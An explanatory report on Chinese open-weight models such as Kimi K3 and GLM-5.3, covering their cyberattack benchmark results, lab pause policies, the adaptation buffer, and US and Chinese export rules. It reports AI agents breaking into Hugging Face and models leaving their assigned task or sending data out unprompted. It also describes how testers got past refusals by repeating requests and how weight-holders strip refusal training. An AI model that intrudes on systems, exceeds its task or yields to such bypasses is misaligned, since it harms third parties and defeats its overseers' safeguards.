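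Under the February version, Anthropic would consider a delay if it had a "significant lead", or if there was strong evidence that all developers of highly capable models were taking robust safety measures. Anthropic wrote that it "will not necessarily delay AI development and deployment" if competitors were advancing with weaker protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, explains the reasoning. If one careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

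A close Chinese competitor matters more under Anthropic's rules than under OpenAI's. OpenAI can loosen its requirements only after another developer has released a dangerous system. Anthropic will consider slowing down only if it has a significant lead or good evidence that its competitors are careful. Even if every American lab agreed to be careful, a Chinese developer a few months behind could leave Anthropic with neither the lead nor the evidence.

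Google DeepMind's chief executive expressed a similar concern in early 2026. According to Semafor, he and Anthropic's chief executive suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

OpenAI would have to announce any use of its clause, so it should be easy to notice. With Anthropic it would be harder to notice, because a decision not to delay a model leaves little trace. K3 would have been a weak justification for either company, because it was well behind the newest American models in cybersecurity and so did not make their most dangerous abilities freely available.

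### The delays of 2026

Some of the year's most important delays came just before and after K3's release. Anthropic took Fable 5 off the market from 12 to 30 June because of US export controls. The government had imposed them after Amazon researchers reported that they could get around the model's safeguards.

OpenAI slowed its work in August after its agents broke into Hugging Face and it found that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. The company paused two weeks of the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It also put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said the affected work would stay paused for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements.

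On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under its framework, the first time it had rated any model at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, with the right tools, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. The rating required stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI later said it had also paused training and testing of its most powerful models in September, despite the competitive disadvantage, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*.

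These pauses are strong evidence that a lab can slow down despite Chinese competition, since OpenAI stopped valuable work within weeks of K3's launch. But OpenAI was under intense scrutiny, and its agents had just attacked another company. A lab might not pause if its tests raised only a vague doubt about a model that customers were waiting for.

OpenAI was still concerned about competition during the August pause. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says it is urgent to prepare for similar developments outside the company. In December OpenAI proposed that all leading developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, so that careful companies would not lose business to careless ones. The proposal would remove the pressure Chinese developers put on American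 labs only if those developers accepted the same thresholds.

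## What changes when anyone can download a capable model?

Anthropic could take Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 because the model ran only on servers it or its partners controlled. Moonshot could stop selling access to Kimi K3, but it could not take back the copies people have downloaded. This permanence is an advantage for most users, since nobody can change or withdraw a model they have built a product on. It is a danger when the model can help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon.

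### What the developer can no longer do

A company that hosts a model can train it to refuse harmful requests, run separate programs that check requests and answers, watch accounts for suspicious patterns and ban people who misuse the service. If someone gets around these safeguards, the company can fix them for every user at once. If the company publishes the weights, only the refusal training goes with them, and AISI warns that people who have the weights can often undo it easily. CAISI adds that this is true no matter how well a model resists prompts designed to trick it. An open model's refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker could get from it.

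Recent Chinese models refuse little even when nobody has tampered with them. The safety nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 cyberattack tasks and biology tasks that could serve medicine or weapons, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's cybersecurity tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

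Most people rent open models from a host, which can monitor and ban its customers. But an attacker can pick a careless host or run a private copy. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that models running on local hardware have ended any hope of detecting misuse for weapons of mass destruction. That is true of small models, but the largest ones still need expensive machines, so fewer people can run them privately.

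People who download a model can compress it to run on fewer chips. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for K3, but *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a version compressed by another developer, QuantTrio, runs on one server with eight Nvidia H200s. It stores most of K3's 2.8 trillion weights in 2.5 bits each and takes up roughly 0.9 terabytes, which fits in the eight chips' combined memory of about 1.1 terabytes. Compression usually makes a model somewhat less accurate. At $4 per chip-hour, renting the server would cost $32 an hour, which a criminal group could easily afford.

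### How capabilities spread without a download

Capabilities also become cheaper to reproduce from scratch. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write a model's performance *p* as

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)),

where *i* is the money a developer spends on training computation, *f*ₕ converts dollars into operations, and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Better chips improve *f*ₕ and better algorithms improve *f*ₐ.

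These improvements have two effects, which *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) described for training data. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach over time, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model. The developers with the largest budgets therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, even while others catch up on earlier ones.

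Suppose the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A capability that costs $100 million today will cost a ninth as much, or about $11 million, in two years. A lab that still spends $100 million then will get a model that would cost $900 million to train today.

| Years from now | Cost of today's $100 million capability | Cost today of the model that $100 million will buy |
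|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $33 million | $300 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $900 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $2.7 billion |
| 4 | $1.2 million | $8.1 billion |

The cost of training a model to a given level of performance can realistically fall threefold a year. In Pilz and colleagues' main example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or almost fourfold a year.

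In the example, a group with $1.2 million would have to wait four years before it could afford to train the model. If the developer publishes the weights, the group can skip the wait and pay only to run the model. AISI estimated that a full attempt at one of its simulated network attacks, using up to 100 million tokens, cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The leaders keep their advantage only while better performance is useful. Classifiers of handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and larger budgets have barely improved them since. If a dangerous capability has a ceiling like this, followers will eventually match the leaders. Pilz and colleagues also point out that a leading lab may not notice a dangerous ability until the model is widely available, in which case the lab's lead provides no early warning.

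### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's appearance in frontier models and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Pilz and colleagues call this period the "critical period". During it, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, meaning the most capable models at any given time, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to attack a power grid. Training frontier models takes huge numbers of chips, so governments can hope to track who is doing it. Restricting a fixed capability gets harder every year, because the computing power it requires keeps falling. She compares the problem to a world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium,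 until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* also uses the nuclear comparison. Controlling nuclear weapons has taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those controls were somewhat enforceable because bombs depend on enriched uranium, a scarce physical material. Once a model's weights are public, no such material limits their spread.

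Toner supports keeping new frontier models private for a time, because that lengthens the buffer, and better forecasting, because it lets people start preparing earlier. But she objects to trying to block access indefinitely, which she thinks would be invasive and ineffective.

The buffer can be longer than the gap of four to eight months that most evaluators find between American and Chinese releases. It starts before the American release if defenders get the model early, and it continues after the Chinese launch if the developer holds back the weights.

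### What K3 could do in a cyberattack

The July 2026 test by two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, is the best evidence on how dangerous K3 was when Moonshot published it. The test had two exercises. In the first, ExploitBench, the model is told about a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine and has to turn it into a working attack. The benchmark contains 41 such flaws, all found since 2023. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that it gives credit for 16 stages of progress, the last of which is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target's machine. The second exercise was a 32-step attack on AISI's simulated company network.

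| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | – | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

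Both of K3's headline results are imprecise. K3 failed on all 41 flaws, but this does not prove that it could never succeed, because a model with a 7 percent chance of success on each flaw would still fail all 41 about once in 20 times. Its one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The steps also differ in difficulty, so reaching step 17 does not mean K3 did half the work.

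The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones. It had no defenders or defensive software, its designers had built in a route to the end, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. The lack of a penalty matters particularly for a model that usually fails. If K3 succeeds one time in ten, an attacker who tries 22 times has a 90 percent chance of at least one success. In the simulation, the failed attempts only used computing time, but on a real network each one might alert the company.

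The institutes ran only some of their usual tests because of how K3 was hosted, and they based its overall cybersecurity score on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison exaggerates how much an ordinary attacker would gain by choosing an American model.

Open models improved quickly after that. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular gave it 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once and refused none. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. The gap was much smaller on a narrower task tested by Anthropic, where GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12 percent of attempts and Anthropic's own Mythos did so in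 14 percent. As in AISI's tests of GLM-5.2, the Chinese model was closest to the frontier on short tasks and further behind on long ones. NIST estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind in cybersecurity overall.

### What happened when Moonshot removed the hacking data

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to attackers before publishing it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as its training expanded. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises in the reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it planned to publish and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

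Moonshot then compared this filtered version with a similar one trained without the filtering. Its internal test uses recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, such as the core of the Linux operating system, with the software's normal protections on. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to make the program run an attacker's code. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5 percent of the tasks and the filtered one on 81.0 percent.

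Filtering had a real but small effect. It doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5 to 19 percent of tasks, but K3 had succeeded on only 33 percent on the same test, according to Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5*. Without filtering, the new model would have improved on K3 by 57.5 points, and filtering removed about a sixth of that gain. Colville concludes that removing dangerous data slows the growth of hacking ability but does not stop it while general coding ability keeps improving. That makes sense, because a programmer who understands code well enough to repair a subtle flaw already knows most of what is needed to exploit it. Someone who downloads the model may also be able to restore some of what Moonshot left out.

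Filtering is still worth doing because it makes the model less capable, while refusal training only trains it to decline requests. In September, Z.ai and the consultancy Concordia AI had suggested filtering as a safety measure for open models. Moonshot's comparison is unusually useful because it measures the benefit, and other developers could publish the same comparison.

Moonshot also said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. Maier reports that the company argued K3.1 Pro met this standard because it was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The announcement came a week after China proposed export controls on AI hacking tools, so Moonshot may also have had legal reasons to be careful.

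The weakness of this principle is that attackers can use an open model more freely than an equally capable closed one, whose owner can block requests and ban accounts. Colville reports that Artificial Analysis found K3.1 Pro refused nothing on safety grounds. A better standard would be how much K3.1 Pro adds to what attackers could already download.

### How much does one more open model add?

Withholding a model protects almost nobody if a similar one is already public. Moonshot's own table supports this defence of releasing K3.1 Pro. On the internal test where K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, another open-weight model, scored 85.7, according to IT之家. But Artificial Analysis ranked K3.1 Pro above every other open-weight model on its cybersecurity tests. Whether the defence holds therefore depends on which test better reflects what attackers need.

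The argument is also weaker for a series of releases than for a single one. Each developer can point to the previous model and call its own contribution small, but the contributions add up. ExploitBench shows how much they added up to in about five months.

| Open-weight model | First available | ExploitBench score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 24% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
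| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 54% | IT之家 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 75% | IT之家 |

The last two scores come from Moonshot's table, and differences in set-up may account for some of the rise. Even so, K3.1 Pro scored about as high as the best American models had averaged in July. By October, the leading American models had improved, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent. This benchmark can't measure any improvement beyond that, but harder tests still separate the models. On ExploitGym, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored 42 percent and K3.1 Pro scored 21 percent.

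### The benefits of open weights

Defenders can use the same abilities as attackers, and a cheap model lets more of them do so. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes an experiment by the Israeli company A Security, which had seven models look for flaws in web applications, each with 14 hidden flaws. The company built the applications for the experiment, so no model could have seen them in training. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws in every run, at $0.81 per confirmed flaw. GLM-5.3 found 86 percent. None of the five closed models, from OpenAI, Google and xAI, found more than that, and they cost between $9.54 and $31.85 per confirmed flaw.

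These costs leave out part of the work, such as finding where to look, and the experiment did not include any of Anthropic's models. DeepSeek's model also strayed outside its assigned task more often than the others. This would matter little to an attacker, but a company testing its own network might find the model probing someone else's system. Still, the results support Moonshot's claim that open models help organisations check old software that nobody has reviewed for years. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai made a similar case for GLM-5.3, which it launched with a service that scans code for flaws.

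Published weights also let outsiders study a model in ways that a hosted service does not allow. AISI uses open models for some of its own safety research. In autumn 2026, the research firm Cohere Labs found that a locally run version of Alibaba's Qwen sometimes tried to contact Alibaba's servers without being told to. In fewer than one in 100,000 tasks, it tried to upload a short line of text. Colville reports that several security companies then reproduced the behaviour and thought it was more likely an accident of training than a deliberate back door. The episode suggests that running a Chinese model privately may not always keep data on the user's own systems, but outsiders could investigate it so thoroughly only because they had the weights.

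A third argument is that if only a few companies control the best models, those companies and their governments decide who may use them and for what. Moonshot wrote that it wanted to spread cyber defence widely "rather than concentrating it in a few proprietary systems". The brief loss of access to Fable 5 in June gave foreign customers a practical reason to worry about this. Moonshot gains commercially from the argument, but people with no stake in the company share the concern. Toner, for example, fears that strict controls on access would damage freedom.

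Keeping a model closed does not make it safe, either. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which used an open model to investigate the attack.

The case for open weights is stronger in cybersecurity than in biology. A defender who finds a flaw in a program can fix it, so a good model helps both attackers and defenders. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it used for comparison. Attack is so much easier than defence in biology that cheaper access for everyone is unlikely to help defenders as much as attackers.

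### What can defenders do in four to eight months?

The release of K3.1 Pro gives an idea of how long the buffer is. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 5 November, Chinese time. Colville puts K3.1 Pro three points behind Mythos 5 on one important cybersecurity benchmark. If the comparison is fair, the selected organisations had almost seven months to find and fix their flaws before a model of that kind was free to download. Everyone else had less than five months, starting from the first release of Fable 5, whose filters blocked much of the relevant work.

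Seven months is long enough to patch some kinds of software. Browsers and phones usually update themselves, so a fix can reach most users within weeks. Hospital equipment and factory controllers take much longer to update, because operators may have to shut them down to install anything, and some manufacturers no longer exist.

Publishing a fix also creates a danger, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. They then need to turn that flaw into a working attack, and Moonshot's internal test measures almost exactly this skill. As open models improve at it, organisations have less time to install each fix.

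If an organisation repairs 20 percent of its remaining weak systems every month, 41 percent (0.8⁴) are still weak after four months and 17 percent after eight. If it repairs 40 percent a month, only 13 percent are still weak after four months. In this example, doubling the pace of repair leaves slightly fewer weak systems than doubling the time available. This supports Toner's view that governments should put most of their effort into using the buffer.

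For cybersecurity, she suggests teaching the operators of power grids and similar systems what to expect, building the best models into common defensive software before attackers have equivalents, and planning how to recover from a major attack. She offers these as examples and says she isn't an expert in the field. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has similarly advised organisations to strengthen their basic protections and use AI in their defences. Pilz and colleagues add that labs may not build defensive tools unless governments pay for them, and that tools that act on sensitive networks without waiting for human approval may need legal permission. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make the general case for such measures in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, arguing that as more developers reach advanced capabilities, controlling who has them becomes less practical and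 reducing the harm they cause becomes more important.

Developers can lengthen the buffer a little. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for safety testing and first offered it only to trusted partners. Moonshot waited 12 days between launching K3.1 Pro and publishing its weights. A few extra weeks help if the developer gives early access to people who maintain widely used software, but they are not enough time to replace old equipment.

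Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, particularly if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive together. She also does not expect adaptation to work as well against AI systems that escape human control as against human attackers.

In biology, some defences do not depend on AI. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders, and governments can control laboratory equipment and stockpile protective gear. Other defences, such as a universal flu vaccine, will take far longer than eight months. When Toner wrote, she thought it was already clear that models would soon help novices make known pathogens, so for that threat the buffer began before either K3 or K3.1 Pro existed.

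## How are governments trying to control open-weight models?

Western governments have mostly restricted Chinese models inside their own agencies. As of October 2026, the United States had not banned private companies from using Chinese weights, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The US had also not put the developers on the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a licence to receive American technology. That month, China proposed export licences for its strongest models, the most direct attempt so far to control publication.

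### Bans on Chinese models in government

In February 2025, Australia told its government departments to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and devices. The Czech government banned the products from its public administration that July. Both governments worried that data would reach the Chinese state. Neither ban stopped private citizens from using DeepSeek's app.

American restrictions began with the military. The defence act for the 2026 fiscal year gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove AI made by DeepSeek or its parent fund, High-Flyer, according to ETO's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4*. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* reports that the act also bars intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek's model. The Department of Homeland Security then ordered civilian agencies, such as the Treasury and the State Department, to remove DeepSeek. It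 signed the order on 24 July 2026, eight days after Kimi K3's launch, but did not publish it until 19 October, according to Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei’s AI Chips* (2026).

The No Adversarial AI Act would go further. Members of both parties introduced it in June 2025 to bar federal agencies from buying or operating AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, PYMNTS reports. A government council would publish a list of banned models and update it every 180 days, according to EcomCrew's *Bipartisan Bill Would Permanently Bar Chinese AI From U.S. Federal Agencies*. Agencies could get exemptions for purposes such as research. The bill was not among the enacted laws in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), last updated in January. One of its sponsors, the Republican congressman John Moolenaar, was still calling for such a ban in November, so the bill does not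 seem to have passed since.

| US measure | What it restricts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Defence act for 2026, section 1532 | DeepSeek and High-Flyer in Pentagon systems | Law |
| Homeland Security order 2026-01 | DeepSeek, and products built on its models, in civilian agencies | Signed July 2026 |
| No Adversarial AI Act | AI from four countries in federal agencies | Introduced June 2025 |
| China FIREWALL Act | Models from "foreign entities of concern", and software built on them, in federal agencies | Introduced October 2026 |
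| Senate defence bill for 2027, section 1651 | Models from at least ten Chinese developers, and their derivatives, at the Pentagon | Proposed |

The newer measures also cover software that other companies build on Chinese weights. Zhou reports that section 1651 of the Senate bill defines a derivative as a model whose weights or training outputs come in substantial part from a restricted one. This would include models made by fine-tuning, distilling, compressing or merging a restricted model. Without this provision, a contractor could rename a Chinese model and sell it to the Pentagon.

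It is harder to say which models the definition covers. DeepSeek used R1's answers to fine-tune versions of Meta's Llama, so an American model can be a derivative of a Chinese one. Nvidia distributes a compressed version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*. A buyer who saw only Nvidia's name might not realise the model was Chinese.

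### Why rules about a service fit weights poorly

Two committees of the House of Representatives began questioning private companies in April 2026. They wrote to Airbnb, whose customer-service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen, and to Anysphere, the maker of the coding assistant Cursor. Jones (2026), in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, notes that Anysphere released its Composer 2 model before disclosing that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi.

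The letter to Airbnb published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) gives three reasons for concern about Chinese models. First, Chinese law requires them to reflect official values, so their answers may be censored. Second, they are easier to misuse. The letter cites CAISI's finding that DeepSeek R1 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used common tricks, compared with 8 percent for American models. Third, a company using a model through a remote connection may send customer data to a supplier that must cooperate with Chinese intelligence.

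Only the first two concerns necessarily apply when an American company runs the weights on American servers. Lindy, for example, sends its DeepSeek V4 requests to an American host rather than to DeepSeek. Blocking DeepSeek's app or website would not affect Lindy. Neither would a rule against sending data to China, unless the software running the model contacted Chinese servers on its own. The committees evidently understood the difference, because they asked Airbnb whether it used each model through an API, ran it itself or rented it from a third party.

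The Homeland Security order bans both DeepSeek's own service and products that other companies developed with its models. According to Freedom Bunker, the department justified the order by pointing to DeepSeek's servers in China, the personal data it collects at sign-up and the possibility that it tracks users. These reasons all concern DeepSeek's own service, which users of the other companies' products may never contact.

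A better reason to worry about the weights themselves comes from research by the security company CrowdStrike, which the committees cite. It found that DeepSeek's model wrote insecure code more often when a request contained terms that are politically sensitive in China. A bias like this stays in the model wherever it runs, but a company can test for it and retrain the model or choose another. It is therefore more a reason to require testing in sensitive uses than to ban every use.

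The committees' position has moved in this direction. By July, when they extended the inquiry to DoorDash, they were describing lower costs and customisation as practical reasons to use Chinese models. The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026) calls for stronger American open-weight models and for safeguards in sensitive uses.

The House Homeland Security Committee published the joint findings on 20 November. According to the findings, Chinese open-weight models are already widespread in the American economy, often in ways that are hard to track, and no American open model matches them on price and performance. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists some of the 12 recommendations. Under these, the federal government would ban Chinese models from its systems and from contract work, remove them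 from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop cybersecurity grants from paying for them. None of the recommendations listed there would ban ordinary commercial use.

The committees' chairmen compare the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap and which later cost billions of dollars to remove. The comparison is only partly right, because a company can replace a model by changing software, without sending anyone to take down a telephone mast. It can also keep using the old weights while it prepares to switch.

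### The June 2026 order against American models

The US government's strongest intervention of 2026 was against an American developer. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

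Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. From the evidence it had heard about, the method amounted to asking the model to read a body of code and fix the flaws, which Anthropic said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also do. It argued that if officials applied the same standard to every developer, none could release a new frontier model. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent process.

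The legal basis was also new. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department relied on its power over emerging technologies and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. Export rules normally apply when goods, software or technical information reach a foreigner. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet was not an export if the user received no code or technology. A company with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority.

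On 26 June the department exempted some trusted organisations from the rule for Mythos 5, and Fable 5 returned to the market days later. Although the order was short-lived, it made Chinese developers' argument for open-weight models more convincing. Z.ai made GLM-5.2 available the day after the order and promoted it as intelligence that no government could withdraw. This was true of downloaded copies, which such an order could not reach.

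### The American argument after K3

K3's launch in July revived the idea of a broader ban. The Trump administration was reportedly considering one with a small group of advisers, to prevent a crippling cyberattack and protect the American lead (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models had to meet the same standards as American ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that there were no detailed safety standards for American models yet.

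On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published the open letter mentioned earlier, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". About 25 companies signed at first, including Microsoft, Meta and Palantir, according to Park's *25 Tech Giants Defend Open-Weight AI. The Two Biggest Didn't Show*. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which reproduces the text. OpenAI, Google, Amazon, IBM and SpaceX had joined. Several companies known to use or test Chinese models had also signed, including Coinbase, Siemens and DoorDash, to which the House committees wrote that same week.

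The letter argues that open weights lower costs, increase competition and let customers keep control of their data. It accepts that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but says that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. The signatories ask for computing power for researchers and start-ups, shared data and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions". They also want the government to pursue unlawful copying of closed models without restricting distillation in general.

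The text never mentions China, so a company could sign it and still support limits specific to Chinese models. The long list of signatories is therefore weaker evidence of opposition to such limits than it looks.

#### What OpenAI and Anthropic want

OpenAI's statements leave room for such limits. When it released its own open-weight models, it said in *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) that it wanted AI to be widely available. Two days before the letter, a spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese open models was "not an argument against openness" but a reason for a national framework. The framework would let the government evaluate new models quickly and give the best tools to cyber defenders. OpenAI had not explained how the framework would apply to open weights. Its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing" but did not directly say he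 opposed a ban. One of its executives had warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology, according to Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026).

Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign the letter. Three days after the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a statement that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities a public good.

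His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. This danger doesn't depend on whether the AI's weights are public, since a government could train it in secret and give it only to its army. His second fear is misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may increase that risk, but that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not reduce it, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

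Amodei instead asks for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also rejects the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and says the opposite seems likely in biology.

Amodei's argument against a ban on business use is sound. The proposal for tests has a gap, which he partly acknowledges. An American regulator could keep a model that failed off the American market, but a Chinese developer could still publish the weights for everyone else. Amodei writes that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks this may be possible because biological weapons threaten China as well.

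Companies on both sides of this argument have money at stake. Besides Nvidia, which wants to sell chips, Forlini names companies such as Replit, which builds products on other developers' models and can pay less when those models are open. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that compete with the free open ones. David Sacks, who advises the administration on AI, has warned that strict rules could protect the largest companies from competition.

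### China's Announcement No. 48

China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48 on 16 October 2026. It proposes 40 additions, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports that officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to the best models since June, in meetings that involved Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu.

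The announcement contains a registration duty that applied at once and a draft catalogue that did not. The duty lasts until the new catalogue takes effect. A company must register with the commerce ministry before it exports any of the 40 technologies, including exports that were already under way. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, lists what counts:

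- transferring ownership of a technology to someone outside China;
- allowing someone abroad to use a technology located in China;
- putting a technology under foreign ownership or control;
- anything else that the ministry specifies later.

*技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, gives licensing model weights as an example of the second kind. This does not mean that publishing weights for everyone always counts. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases. The rule on foreign control would also cover cases such as Meta's attempt to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. China had the purchase reversed after a security review.

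#### What the draft prohibits and restricts

The draft would prohibit the export of six AI technologies and require a licence for 17. The prohibited group includes AI that writes and disguises malicious code well enough to attack critical infrastructure or government systems. It also includes models trained on "core data", the information China considers most damaging if leaked. The design of some AI chips would need a licence, as would tools that find software vulnerabilities if they meet certain benchmarks.

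For most large models, the important entry is the one on core technology, which covers weights, unpublished source code, architecture and training methods. A model falls under it if it meets any one of three tests:

| Test | Threshold | Chinese models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 10²⁶ operations | None as of 20 October |
| Size | 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8 as of 20 October; later Kimi K3.1 Pro |
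| Ranking | World's top ten at the time of export | Depends on the ranking |

The computing test is strict by Chinese standards. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Using the formula from the discussion of training costs, a model like K3, with 104 billion active weights, would reach the threshold only after training on

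10²⁶ / (6 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴ tokens,

or 160 trillion, about ten times as many as Moonshot used to pre-train K2. The size test catches K3 easily because it counts all the weights, including the experts that are idle for a given token. A developer could avoid it by stopping just below two trillion parameters.

The ranking test is the least predictable. A model can qualify on overall performance, a specialised skill, safety, training efficiency or usage, and the draft names no official ranking. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash is small and cheap, but it might count as globally leading because it was the most used model on OpenRouter in October. A developer could also need a licence one month but not the next because a competitor released a better model.

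The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* says the size limit applies to models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category than core data. The two law firms treat important data as a separate ground for control, so by their reading a model of K3's size would need a licence whatever data its developer used.

#### The exemptions

Foreign customers could still use a restricted model through an app, a website or an API without a licence. The draft also does not cover lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. But installing the model on servers abroad would count as an export. This is almost the reverse of the American order in June, which treated online access to a closed model as an export.

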